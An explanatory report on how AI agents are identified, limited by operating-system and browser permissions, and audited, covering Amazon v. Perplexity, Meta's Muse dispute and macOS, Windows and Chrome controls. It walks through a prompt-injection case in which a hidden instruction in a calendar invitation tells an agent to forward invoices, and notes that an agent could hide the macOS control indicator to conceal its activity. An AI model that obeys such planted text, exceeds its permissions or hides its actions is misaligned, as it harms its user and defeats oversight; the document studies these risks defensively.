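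In October 2025, Microsoft said support for Entra and consumer accounts was coming soon to Copilot Actions. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced an early preview in which agents run in separate Windows sessions. Windows gives each session either a local identity or one backed by Entra, and attributes everything in the session to that identity. But the first release supported only non-interactive sessions, so it didn't suit agents that click through desktop programs, and Microsoft didn't mention consumer accounts in the announcement.

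Coding agents, which are among the most widely used agents on PCs, often run in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, which dates from June 2026 or later, offers a way to tag the processes that these agents start. But it still says in the future tense that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions", so using Entra doesn't guarantee that a company's logs already make this distinction.

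### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for agents to sign the requests they send to websites. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted it in 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, formed a working group on it that year. It works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own domain.
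2. When the agent sends a request, the company's software signs parts of it, including the website's name, with the secret key. It attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It can also attach the address of the published key.
3. The website fetches the published key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
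4. If both are valid, the website knows that the request came from someone who holds that company's secret key. It then decides whether to serve the page.

A dishonest website can't reuse the signature elsewhere, because the signature covers the name of the site it was meant for. Someone who copies the request could resend it to the same site before the signature expires, so the agent can include a code that the site accepts only once.

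No central authority issues the keys. Anyone with a domain can publish one, which is good for new companies, but a valid signature from an unknown domain gives a website little reason to trust the agent. Many sites will therefore rely on somebody's list of acceptable agents. Cloudflare already keeps such a list and can check signatures for the websites it serves, so it could gain much of the power that root programmes have over certificates.

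The signature identifies the company but not Maria. That protects her privacy, but a site then needs her session or a token to know who the agent is acting for. If the company gave each customer a separate long-lasting key, websites could use it to recognise that customer across the web, much as ad firms use third-party cookies.

Signing is easiest for an agent in a data centre. OpenAI, for example, signed the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which used a remote browser. Signing is harder for an agent on Maria's laptop, because a secret key inside every copy of the software wouldn't stay secret for long. The company could keep the key on its own server and sign requests for each copy, but it would first need to verify that the copy was genuine.

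### What a device can vouch for

Device attestation can help with that check. Most recent phones and many PCs contain a chip with a secret key that ordinary software can't extract, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. The agent company's server sends a random number to Maria's phone. The phone returns a signed statement that describes the device and the app making the request. The statement includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old statement. Apple's version for apps is App Attest, and Google's is Play Integrity.

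Since 2022, Apple has also offered a version for websites, called Private Access Tokens, that lets a site check that a visitor has a genuine Apple device without learning which one. Apple checks the device, and another company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs a token without seeing the number it is signing. Neither company should be able to connect the token to the visit.

Neither system proves that a person is using the device. If an agent operates Safari on Maria's Mac, the Mac is still genuine and can still get a token.

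| Mechanism | Who issues the credential | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Apple or a certification authority | Who published the program, and that nobody has altered it | For whom it acts, and which actions are its own |
| Separate Windows account | Windows | That an action on this PC came from the agent's session | Who the agent is to outside services |
| Entra agent identity | The organisation, through Microsoft's directory | Which registered agent acted, to services that use Entra | Agents that nobody registered |
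| Web Bot Auth | The agent's company, on its own domain | Which company's key signed the request | For whom it acts, and whether unsigned requests come from people |
| Device attestation | The device or operating system vendor | That the device, and sometimes the app, is genuine | Whether a person or an agent is using it |

### Web Environment Integrity

In spring 2023, Google engineers published Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to bring attestation to the whole web. It attracted wide attention in July. The engineers wanted to give websites a better way to detect fake ad views, automated accounts, cheating in games and stolen logins. Many sites detected these by fingerprinting browsers, a practice Google was trying to reduce.

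Under the proposal, a web page would ask the browser for a token and supply a digest of the request that the token would protect. The browser would pass the digest to an attester, a party able to assess the device, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The attester would sign a verdict on whether the device and its software were genuine, and bind it to the digest so that nobody could attach it to a different request. The page would send the token to the website's server, which would check the signature and decide whether to trust the attester.

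Critics objected that this would let websites choose their visitors' software. A bank or video service could refuse anyone whose browser or operating system lacked an approved attester, which would be a serious problem for Linux users, new browsers and anyone with a modified device. The likely attesters were the large platform vendors. Google's engineers said they didn't intend to interfere with extensions, but critics expected websites to demand attestations that ruled out ad blockers anyway. Mozilla formally opposed the proposal, and the makers of Brave and Vivaldi, two browsers built on Chrome's engine, also criticised it.

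The engineers had foreseen the risk of exclusion and suggested a holdback, in which the browser would refuse to supply a token for perhaps 5% or 10% of requests, chosen at random. A website that turned away everyone without a token would then lose many genuine customers. Websites could still have used the tokens for statistics, such as estimating how many ad views were fake, but a bank couldn't have used them to block suspicious logins if one honest customer in ten also lacked a token. The holdback would therefore have protected openness by giving up most of the enforcement, and critics doubted that Google would keep it once websites complained.

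Google dropped the proposal on 2 November 2023. It said it would instead work on a narrower tool for Android apps that embed web content, aimed at companies whose video or audio appears in those apps.

A compulsory scheme for agents could have the same problem. If browsers had to prove to websites that they labelled agents accurately, the websites would need evidence that nobody had modified the browser. People could then lose access to websites for using an unusual browser, even if they had never used an agent.

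### Finding agents that don't declare themselves

All of these mechanisms except device attestation need the agent or its maker to cooperate. Without that cooperation, someone has to look for the agent, and a vendor can do so on the device itself.

Microsoft began in May 2026 with tools for finding OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on company PCs, and announced a much larger version at its Ignite conference on 17 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a Dark Reading report, administrators can now find 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft is raising the number to 65. Administrators can then restrict any they haven't approved.

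This is useful to a company that doesn't know what its staff have installed. But the list of 60 types covers only agents that Microsoft already recognises. A programmer can write a simple agent in an afternoon, and anyone can change the code of an open-source one. The second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, so the list will probably always be somewhat out of date.

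The tools also cover only PCs that a company manages, so they miss Maria's home computer unless her firm manages it. An agent running in a data centre leaves no program on her PC for them to find. Finding Claude Code on a laptop doesn't show whether Claude Code or the user changed a particular file.

Websites can also try to detect agents by watching for unusually fast clicks, odd routes through a site or technical traces of a particular browser, and this can work for a while. Amazon detected and blocked an undeclared shopping agent in August 2025, but the agent's maker got around the block within a day. The dispute became the leading American case on whether an agent has to identify itself as one.

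### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. When someone asks it to find an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, and it does so with the user's cookie.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer dated 31 October, gives Amazon's account of its dispute with Perplexity. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser working inside customers' accounts while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity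 refused to label the assistant, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Amazon demanded in the letter that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November 2025.

Amazon argues that it can't protect customers from an agent it can't recognise. Its letter cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. Amazon also complains that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports Amazon's broader argument that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against rogue agents in their systems.

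Perplexity answers that Comet is the customer's tool and that login details stay on the customer's device (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). It also says Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show people more ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon does have such a motive, since it sells search ads, which an agent can ignore, and has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

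Educated Guesswork takes Amazon's complaints one at a time and mostly sides with Perplexity. Prompt injection is a real danger, but so are ordinary browser flaws, and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over those. People who shop through Comet have chosen that experience over Amazon's. As for posing as Chrome, browsers have copied one another's names for decades because websites gave unfamiliar browsers worse pages. Chrome's identifying text includes "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". That history is a good explanation of why a new browser would call itself Chrome, but not of why Perplexity refused to label the assistant separately when Amazon asked, and it is a weak defence of evading a block aimed at the assistant.

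Amazon's claims relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission didn't change that, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity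 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Mozilla joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and three other organisations in supporting Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that the district court misunderstood how Comet works, that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and that Comet stores and returns login cookies as Chrome and Firefox do. The groups also warned that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies a veto over how people use public web pages. Mozilla has its own interest in the case, since a ruling against Comet could have exposed other browser makers to similar claims.

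On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers don't communicate with Amazon's, so Perplexity doesn't access them directly. The assistant can't be the person accessing them either, because it is a tool, however advanced. It is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason.

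The court kept the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open other claims against Perplexity, and a footnote confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

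Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended on how Comet connects to Amazon, so new evidence about that could matter. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users now see a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords.

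The Ninth Circuit therefore decided only that Perplexity's failure to identify its browser agent probably wasn't hacking, not whether such agents must identify themselves. Amazon's terms, which the customer agreed to, still require identification. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks how this affects users, who could face claims from a website even if the agent's maker doesn't. If Maria shopped through an undeclared agent, Amazon might have a better case against her than against Perplexity.

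The ruling may also make identification harder. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. An agent that runs on the user's device is safer under this ruling, but its signing key is also the hardest to keep secret.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Identifying agents has clear benefits. If Maria's agent orders 500 chairs instead of 5, a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent could ask her to confirm. If something goes wrong, she can show she didn't place the order herself. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Undeclared agents also make things worse for people who don't use agents, because websites respond by showing more puzzles, doing more fingerprinting and wrongly blocking more visitors.

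A website can use the label against the user. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify Comet partly so that Amazon could decide whether to let it in. A shop could also charge agents that identify themselves more or hide its discounts from them. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel site that plants a hidden instruction telling agents to book a big suite. With a reliable label, the hotel could show that instruction only to agents, and human visitors would be much less likely to discover it.

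A label can also reveal something about the person. Browsers generally don't tell websites that a visitor uses a screen reader, partly because this would disclose a disability. Someone who can't use a mouse might rely on an agent, and a compulsory label could hint at her disability on every page she visited. Journalists and researchers who test whether a website treats people differently also need to look like ordinary visitors.

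These objections to labeling agents are much stronger for reading than for buying. Someone who reads a public page may have told the website nothing about herself, and the website can usually be protected by limiting how fast any visitor loads pages. When she places an order, she has already signed in under her own name, so labeling her agent takes away little anonymity, and the shop has good reason to want to know whether she approved the order. A duty to identify agents would be easier to justify if it covered purchases, messages and account changes but not ordinary browsing.

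It would also need to limit how websites use the label. Browser makers disguised their browsers as one another's because websites sent worse pages to browsers that identified themselves accurately, and agent makers now have the same incentive to disguise their agents. If Perplexity had labelled its assistant in August 2025, Amazon could have blocked it with a single rule.

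## Limiting what an agent may read and do

An agent that identifies itself correctly can still read far more than its user meant to allow. In autumn 2026, a dispute over Meta's personal agent, Muse, drew public attention to this problem, and Apple began redesigning the Mac's broadest permissions. Microsoft and Google have also built limits for agents, but developers can ignore most of them.

### The dispute over Muse

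Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 with its own permission system. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can only propose an action, and a separate Meta system called Sentinel then allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service and can limit a permission to a single task.

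Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta denied it and said Muse could read them only if the user had switched on both Muse's Messages connector and Full Disk Access. Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets an app read almost every file on the computer, including the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. Aten replied that he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing but understood him to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again.

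Two Mac developers tried to work out what had happened. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own app to open the Messages database, which macOS refused because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When he then tried to open the database by having his app control Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, which some users have given that permission, macOS showed a prompt that Aten would probably have noticed. Jeff Johnson, whom Heer quotes, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

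That is the most likely explanation, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, while only Meta's software enforces the connector setting. If Aten had granted Full Disk Access but refused the connector, only Meta's own code could have kept Muse from reading his messages.

In November, Reuters published tests it had run with help from the staff of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the AI Now Institute, a research group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on Android by reading notifications, without needing a Signal connector. The same requests failed on an iPhone. A phone has to decrypt a message before it can show a preview, so Muse hadn't broken Signal's encryption.

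Meta called the cases isolated and said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's own staff had raised the Signal problem in internal posts, along with a case in which Muse posted bank balances. Meta's defence may be accurate, but a permission can cover more than the user intended. Someone who lets an agent read notifications so that it can remind her of appointments has technically let it read her private messages too, and the people who sent them never agreed to that.

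### Apple's changes to the Mac

iPhones and Macs start from very different positions. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, points out that an iPhone owner can say yes to everything Muse asks for and Muse still can't read her email or her iMessages, because iOS has no permission that would allow it. A Mac owner who says yes to everything exposes nearly the whole disk. Gruber suspects that many people don't know this and assume the Mac protects them as their phone does.

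The Mac does have narrower permissions. Since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in places such as Documents and the desktop, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Full Disk Access overrides most of these restrictions.

On 2 October 2026, Apple told developers that it would tighten Full Disk Access. In the notice, which Gruber reproduces, Apple said that the permission existed so that backup apps could work, and that some developers were using it to expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding. Apple didn't name Muse, but said the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable. Heer objected that plenty of respectable software, including disk utilities and Terminal, relies on the permission, and worried that Apple might reserve it for backups.

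Apple did not go as far. The second test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, kept the permission but made it harder to grant in full. It also split up another broad permission, Device Control and Data Access. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that in macOS 27.2 this was a single switch that let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. Agents and screen readers had to use the same switch.

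| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 test versions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and automation tools that control other apps | One switch covers every app | System & App Protection Override, for chosen apps or for all of them |
| Screen readers and other assistive technology | The same switch | A separate Accessibility setting, with an entitlement for developers |
| Access to protected files | Full Disk Access, on or off | Chosen folders, or full access after a series of warnings |
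| How long a permission to control apps lasts | Until the user withdraws it | Until the user withdraws it, or one use at a time |
| Sign that one app is controlling another | No dedicated indicator | An indicator in the menu bar |

Under the new system, Maria could let her agent control Mail but not Messages. Giving it full access takes several steps, which *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes in a test version. She finds the app on the disk and adds it to a list. The default button then offers a choice of folders. If she chooses to bypass the protections instead, she has to click a red button for each type of data the app could reach before she can turn on full access and enter her password. The equivalent dialog for controlling apps makes her confirm five separate powers, including browsing websites as her, according to *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026).

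In the second test version, an app couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed, so it had to send the user to the settings with written instructions. Apple seems to have addressed this in the third test version with a feature called Private Folders. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reports that apps can now request particular sensitive folders. The prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. A prompt with a number is probably harder to approve absent-mindedly than a general warning about "your data". macOS 27.3 was still in testing in early December 2026, so details may change before release.

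If Aten had been using this version, he could have given Muse access to some folders but not to his messages. macOS would then have blocked Muse from reading the messages, whatever state Meta's connector was in.

Opinions of the redesign vary with what people use their Macs for. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, thinks it could help companies such as Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't fully trust an agent can now try it on one folder. He also notes that Apple's Siri skips the procedure. Tsai quotes Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, complaining that the warnings stop him from running agents unattended even on a Mac with no private data.

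Viticci's prediction depends on agents working properly with partial access, and Apple may have trouble requiring that. Apps in the Mac App Store have to run in a sandbox. Reece mentions that Muse doesn't, so it must be distributed outside the store, where Apple's store rules don't apply. Meta could design Muse not to start without full access, and many users would presumably click all the red buttons.

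The new permissions also have two technical weaknesses. Tsai would like a read-only option, since an app that only needs to read a folder can currently change it too. The menu-bar indicator can also be hidden with a Terminal command. This is useful to some early testers, who had complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator even for window managers they had already approved, but an agent that can run commands might be able to use it to conceal its own activity.

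The biggest limit of Apple's update is that earlier approvals stay in force. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) confirms that the changes apply only to new requests. Anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September will keep sharing the whole disk with it and see no new warning, even though these users' situation prompted Apple to act.

### Microsoft's workspace and containers

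Microsoft started with the agent workspace, an experimental Windows feature that gives Copilot Actions a separate account and desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the PC.

The agent's account starts with little access to the user's files. The agent can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six when they needed it, and a user who objected had to turn the feature off. By December 2025, Microsoft had added a setting for each agent with three options: always allow access, ask every time or never allow it.

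Each option still covered all six folders together, so an agent that needed one spreadsheet could also access the family photos. On the same page, Microsoft lists the principle that permissions should be granular, specific and limited in time. The workspace also lets an agent open any app that an administrator has installed for all users and any folder that every account on the PC can read.

Microsoft's newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), is more precise. It appeared as a preview in June 2026 and became generally available in October. A developer or a company's administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows runs the agent in a container that blocks access to all others. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the release, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the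 website's files, and it may read but not alter the live server's settings. If it tries to alter them as a shortcut, Windows blocks the attempt.

The list is outside the agent's control. A developer can also write "never change the server settings" in the agent's instructions, but a language model may misjudge such a rule, and a prompt injection can make the model ignore it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many commercial safeguards for running in the same process as the agent they supervise. Code that takes over the agent may then take over the safeguard too. A container that the operating system enforces doesn't have this flaw.

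This protection depends on a well-written list of what the agent may access. A developer in a hurry can allow the whole user folder and every network address, and Windows will enforce that list. Microsoft can't easily tell a careless list from a necessary one, because some agents need broad access.

### Chrome's agent and Android's apps

Google's browser agent, which runs on its Gemini models, works in the user's own Chrome and can use the sites they are signed in to. The security design Google published in December 2025 assumes that a web page may fool the model that plans the agent's actions, so Google put several checks around that model.

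The same-origin policy keeps websites from reading one another's data, and Chrome extends it to the agent. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins that the agent may read and a smaller set where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the readable set, Chrome doesn't pass the frame's contents to the model. Chrome uses a separate check to determine whether a new origin is relevant to the task. This check has no access to the text of web pages, so a malicious page can't influence it directly.

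A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each action against the user's request before Chrome carries it out, and can veto it. Google gives this model a description of the action but not the page's raw content, again to keep hidden instructions away from it.

Chrome also asks for the user's permission before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message. The agent's model doesn't receive the password. Another classifier checks the pages the agent reads for prompt injections.

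Google's design is the most complete of those compared here, partly because Google controls both the browser and the agent. It also has the narrowest coverage, since its checks don't apply to a rival's extension that has permission to read every site, or to Perplexity's Comet, even though Comet uses Chrome's engine.

On Android, what an agent can do depends on how it reaches other apps. Google Play has barred autonomous use of the accessibility interface since January 2026, but Google offers alternatives. One is AppFunctions, introduced in Android 16. An app's developer chooses which functions to publish, such as creating a calendar event, and an agent calls them without touching the screen. The agent needs a permission that ordinary apps couldn't get in Android 16.

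Google also announced in February 2026 that Gemini could operate the screens of a few apps, such as food delivery and taxi apps, on some new Samsung and Pixel phones. The app runs in a separate window, and the user can watch and take over. This gives Gemini much of the access that Google Play denies to other companies' agents, which is one reason European regulators have become involved.

Neither alternative affects notifications. An Android user can still let an app read every notification on the phone, as in the Reuters tests. Google has already narrowed this permission once, when Android 15 began hiding messages that contain login codes from most apps with notification access. It could also hide messages sent through private chat apps, though smartwatches and car displays would then need an exemption.

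### An invitation with a hidden instruction

Suppose Maria's agent is moving her supplier meeting from Thursday to Friday. While checking her Friday schedule, it opens a trade fair invitation from a stranger. The invitation ends with an instruction to AI assistants, in white text on a white background, to find the last ten invoices and forward them to an outside address.

The attack works only if the agent reads the invitation, mistakes the line for an instruction, finds the invoices and sends them. Permissions can do little to prevent the first step, because the agent has to read the calendar to move a meeting.

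They can't prevent the mistake itself. Zou and colleagues explain that an operating system checks access to files, network connections and devices, and a hidden instruction is ordinary data that breaks none of its rules. They compare this to a network filter that checks each packet's source and destination but can't recognise a database attack inside one. The operating system therefore has to stop the harm when the agent looks for the invoices or tries to send them.

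| Control | What the agent may use | What happens to the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone isolation | Everything an app can ask for | Safe in the Mail app, which the agent's app can't read |
| macOS 27.3 | Calendar only | Safe, but the agent can't email the supplier either |
| macOS 27.3 | Calendar and Mail | The agent can find and forward them |
| Windows agent workspace | The six folders | Copies saved in Documents are exposed |
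| MXC | Maria's calendar and mail servers only | The agent can't upload them to a strange server, but it can email them |
| Chrome's agent | Her calendar and mail sites | The lists of origins don't stop the email, but the critic or Maria may |

Denying the agent any access to the invoices, as in the first two rows, is the most dependable protection and also the most restrictive. Maria's errand includes a message to the supplier, and once the agent can use Mail to write it, macOS can't allow that email and block others. The setting that prompts her every time doesn't help much, because she would only be approving access to Mail, which she expects the agent to use.

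MXC's list of network addresses stops the agent from sending the files straight to the attacker's server. It doesn't stop the forwarded email, which travels through Maria's own mail server, because that server has to be on the list. Chrome's lists have the same gap, since the agent must be able to type in her mail site. The operating system and the browser check whether Maria has allowed the action, but not whether she would allow the purpose the agent is using it for.

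Chrome's other checks do consider the purpose. Forwarding ten invoices to a stranger has nothing to do with moving a meeting, so the critic should veto it. If it doesn't, Chrome asks Maria before sending the message, and she can see the unfamiliar address. Both checks can fail, because the critic is a model that makes mistakes, and Maria may approve the message out of habit.

A narrower permission would help here. The mail service could offer agents a command that only replies within an existing thread, with no way to choose the recipient. Connectors rarely offer permissions this narrow. Gmail, for instance, has a separate permission for sending mail, but an app that holds it can write to anyone.

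Even that command would fail if the attacker were the supplier. Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to paste last month's prices from competing firms into the reply. The agent would read mail, as Maria allowed, and reply to the right person in the right thread, as she asked, so no rule about recipients would catch the leak. Maria would be safe only if the agent could read only that thread, or if someone checked the reply before it went out.

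Zou and colleagues propose that an operating system for agents should label every piece of text with its origin and keep the label attached as the agent summarises, remembers and uses it. The system could then refuse to email an address that came from a stranger's invitation. This is promising because it doesn't require guessing what anyone intended or relying on a second model's judgement. But Maria wants some outside text to affect what her agent does. The agent would be useless if it ignored the supplier's "Friday suits me", which also comes from outside. Somebody would have to write rules that let outside text set a date but not a recipient, and write similar rules for every other kind of errand.

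Where the task permits, a simpler approach is to remove one of Komoroske's three ingredients (sensitive data, network access and untrusted text). Tsai manually blocks most apps on his Mac from the network and says he worries less about what they can read as a result. Blocking network access suits an agent that sorts photos with a model on the device. Maria's agent has to send a message, so it needs all three ingredients.

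### Which limits a developer can ignore

Browser makers phased out Flash by first offering substitutes, then making users click to run it, then turning it off by default and finally deleting it. The limits on agents are at very different stages of this process, and several are not yet at the first stage.

| Control | Agents it binds | How a developer can avoid it | Nearest stage of a deprecation |
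|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone isolation | Every app | Use a connector or a remote machine | Deleted, or rather never offered |
| macOS 27.3 warnings and choices | Every app that asks for new access | Rely on approvals from before the update | Click to run, with exemptions |
| Private Folders in macOS 27.3 | Apps whose developers use it | Ask for Full Disk Access instead | Substitute |
| Windows agent workspace | Agents designed for it | Run as an ordinary program | Substitute, still experimental |
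| MXC | Agents whose developers or administrators adopt it | Don't adopt it | Substitute |
| Chrome's origin lists and critic | Google's own browser agent | Build an extension or another browser | None |
| Google Play's accessibility rule | Apps in Google Play | Distribute the app elsewhere | Refused by the store |
| Android's Advanced Protection | Apps not labelled as accessibility tools | Rely on users who leave the mode off | Turned off, but only for volunteers |

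Apple is the only vendor to have put an existing, widely used permission for desktop agents on this path. Its approach, including the exemptions, resembles Chrome's treatment of old plug-ins in 2014. Makers of backup and assistive software can request entitlements that keep the old, simpler approval. According to Pogorelec, apps Apple already knows keep that approval for now without an entitlement. Google published the usage figures it used to decide which plug-ins were exempt, while Apple has only promised further details about its entitlements.

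Microsoft may have built the better substitute, but it hasn't restricted the method it is meant to replace. An ordinary Windows program can still run with all the user's powers and operate other programs, and an agent's developer has no obvious reason to give that up. Microsoft has a good reason to go slowly, since companies have decades of Windows software that works this way. It plans to let administrators manage the containers through Agent 365, its service for supervising agents, so businesses may require MXC on their own PCs long before Microsoft requires it on anyone else's. Maria's home computer would then get the protection last, as with most security features that Microsoft sells to companies first.

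Apple's next step would be to address the old approvals. Chrome handled the same problem in September 2018 by making users approve each Flash site again after every restart. Apple could take a much less disruptive approach and have macOS prompt users once, after the update, to confirm whether each app that already has Full Disk Access should keep it.

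## Recording what an agent did

The dispute over Muse and Jason Aten's messages was hard to settle because the evidence was his memory and Meta's account of its own software. A reliable record of which files Muse opened, and which permissions it had at the time, could have settled it in minutes.

### What a record has to contain

An audit log is useful if someone who wasn't there can reconstruct the errand from it. Reconstructing the change to Maria's meeting takes seven pieces of information.

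| Field | Entry for Maria's errand |
|---|---|
| Agent | The maker, product, version and running copy |
| Person | Maria |
| Authority | Her instruction to move the supplier meeting to Friday, and permission to edit that entry |
| Action | Change the date |
| Target | Thursday's meeting with the supplier |
| Result | Succeeded, with the old and new dates |
| Time | 09:05 on Tuesday |

Ordinary logs usually record an action and its time but often omit what authorized it. Without that, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded Maria's instructions or she gave it bad ones. The rules can also change after the action, so *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) proposes keeping every version of a rule's definitions and linking each record to the version that applied.

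They also observe that a rule that lets an agent reach a payments system doesn't specify which payments it may make. Logs have the same problem, since "Sent an email" would describe both the reply to Maria's supplier and the ten invoices forwarded to a stranger.

A good record also covers what the agent read. If a trade fair invitation contains a hidden instruction, the log should show that the agent opened the invitation just before it searched for invoices. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes storing digests of each step's inputs and outputs so that an investigator can find the step where malicious text entered.

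The log should also include refused actions, but an agent may retry one so often that the entries fill the log. Oswal and Cadeddu's system keeps one row for each type of unrecognised action, however many times the agent attempts it.

### Why the maker's own log is weak evidence

Many agents already show their users a history, and the companies that run them can keep much more on their servers. These logs are fine for finding bugs but are weak evidence in a dispute. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a conventional log is "written, stored and displayed by the same party whose behaviour it evidences". They have an interest in this argument because they work for Aurite AI, which builds an alternative, but the argument is correct.

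The company's log can mislead even if the company is honest. Its logging code may have bugs, and an attacker who takes over the agent may also be able to write false entries. If a language model writes the log as a summary of its own work, the summary may be wrong. The company also decides which entries to hand over.

The calendar service has its own log, but if the agent used Maria's session, that log shows the change as hers. The operating system could provide a third record that the agent's maker doesn't control. That record is less reassuring when one company makes both the operating system and the agent.

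### The Windows registry and proxy

Microsoft has published the most detailed design for such a record. It covers connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In May 2025, Microsoft promised to route all traffic between agents and these connectors through an intermediary program, or proxy, and to audit every operation on the user's behalf (Microsoft, 2025).

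A public preview followed in November, which Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes. Origin's *ODR* (2026) fills in many details, because its researchers took the preview's code apart. A call works roughly like this:

1. A developer signs and packages a connector, lists the powers it needs and adds it to the on-device registry, a catalogue that Windows keeps.
2. The agent asks the registry which connectors are available. By default, Windows lists only those that meet its security requirements.
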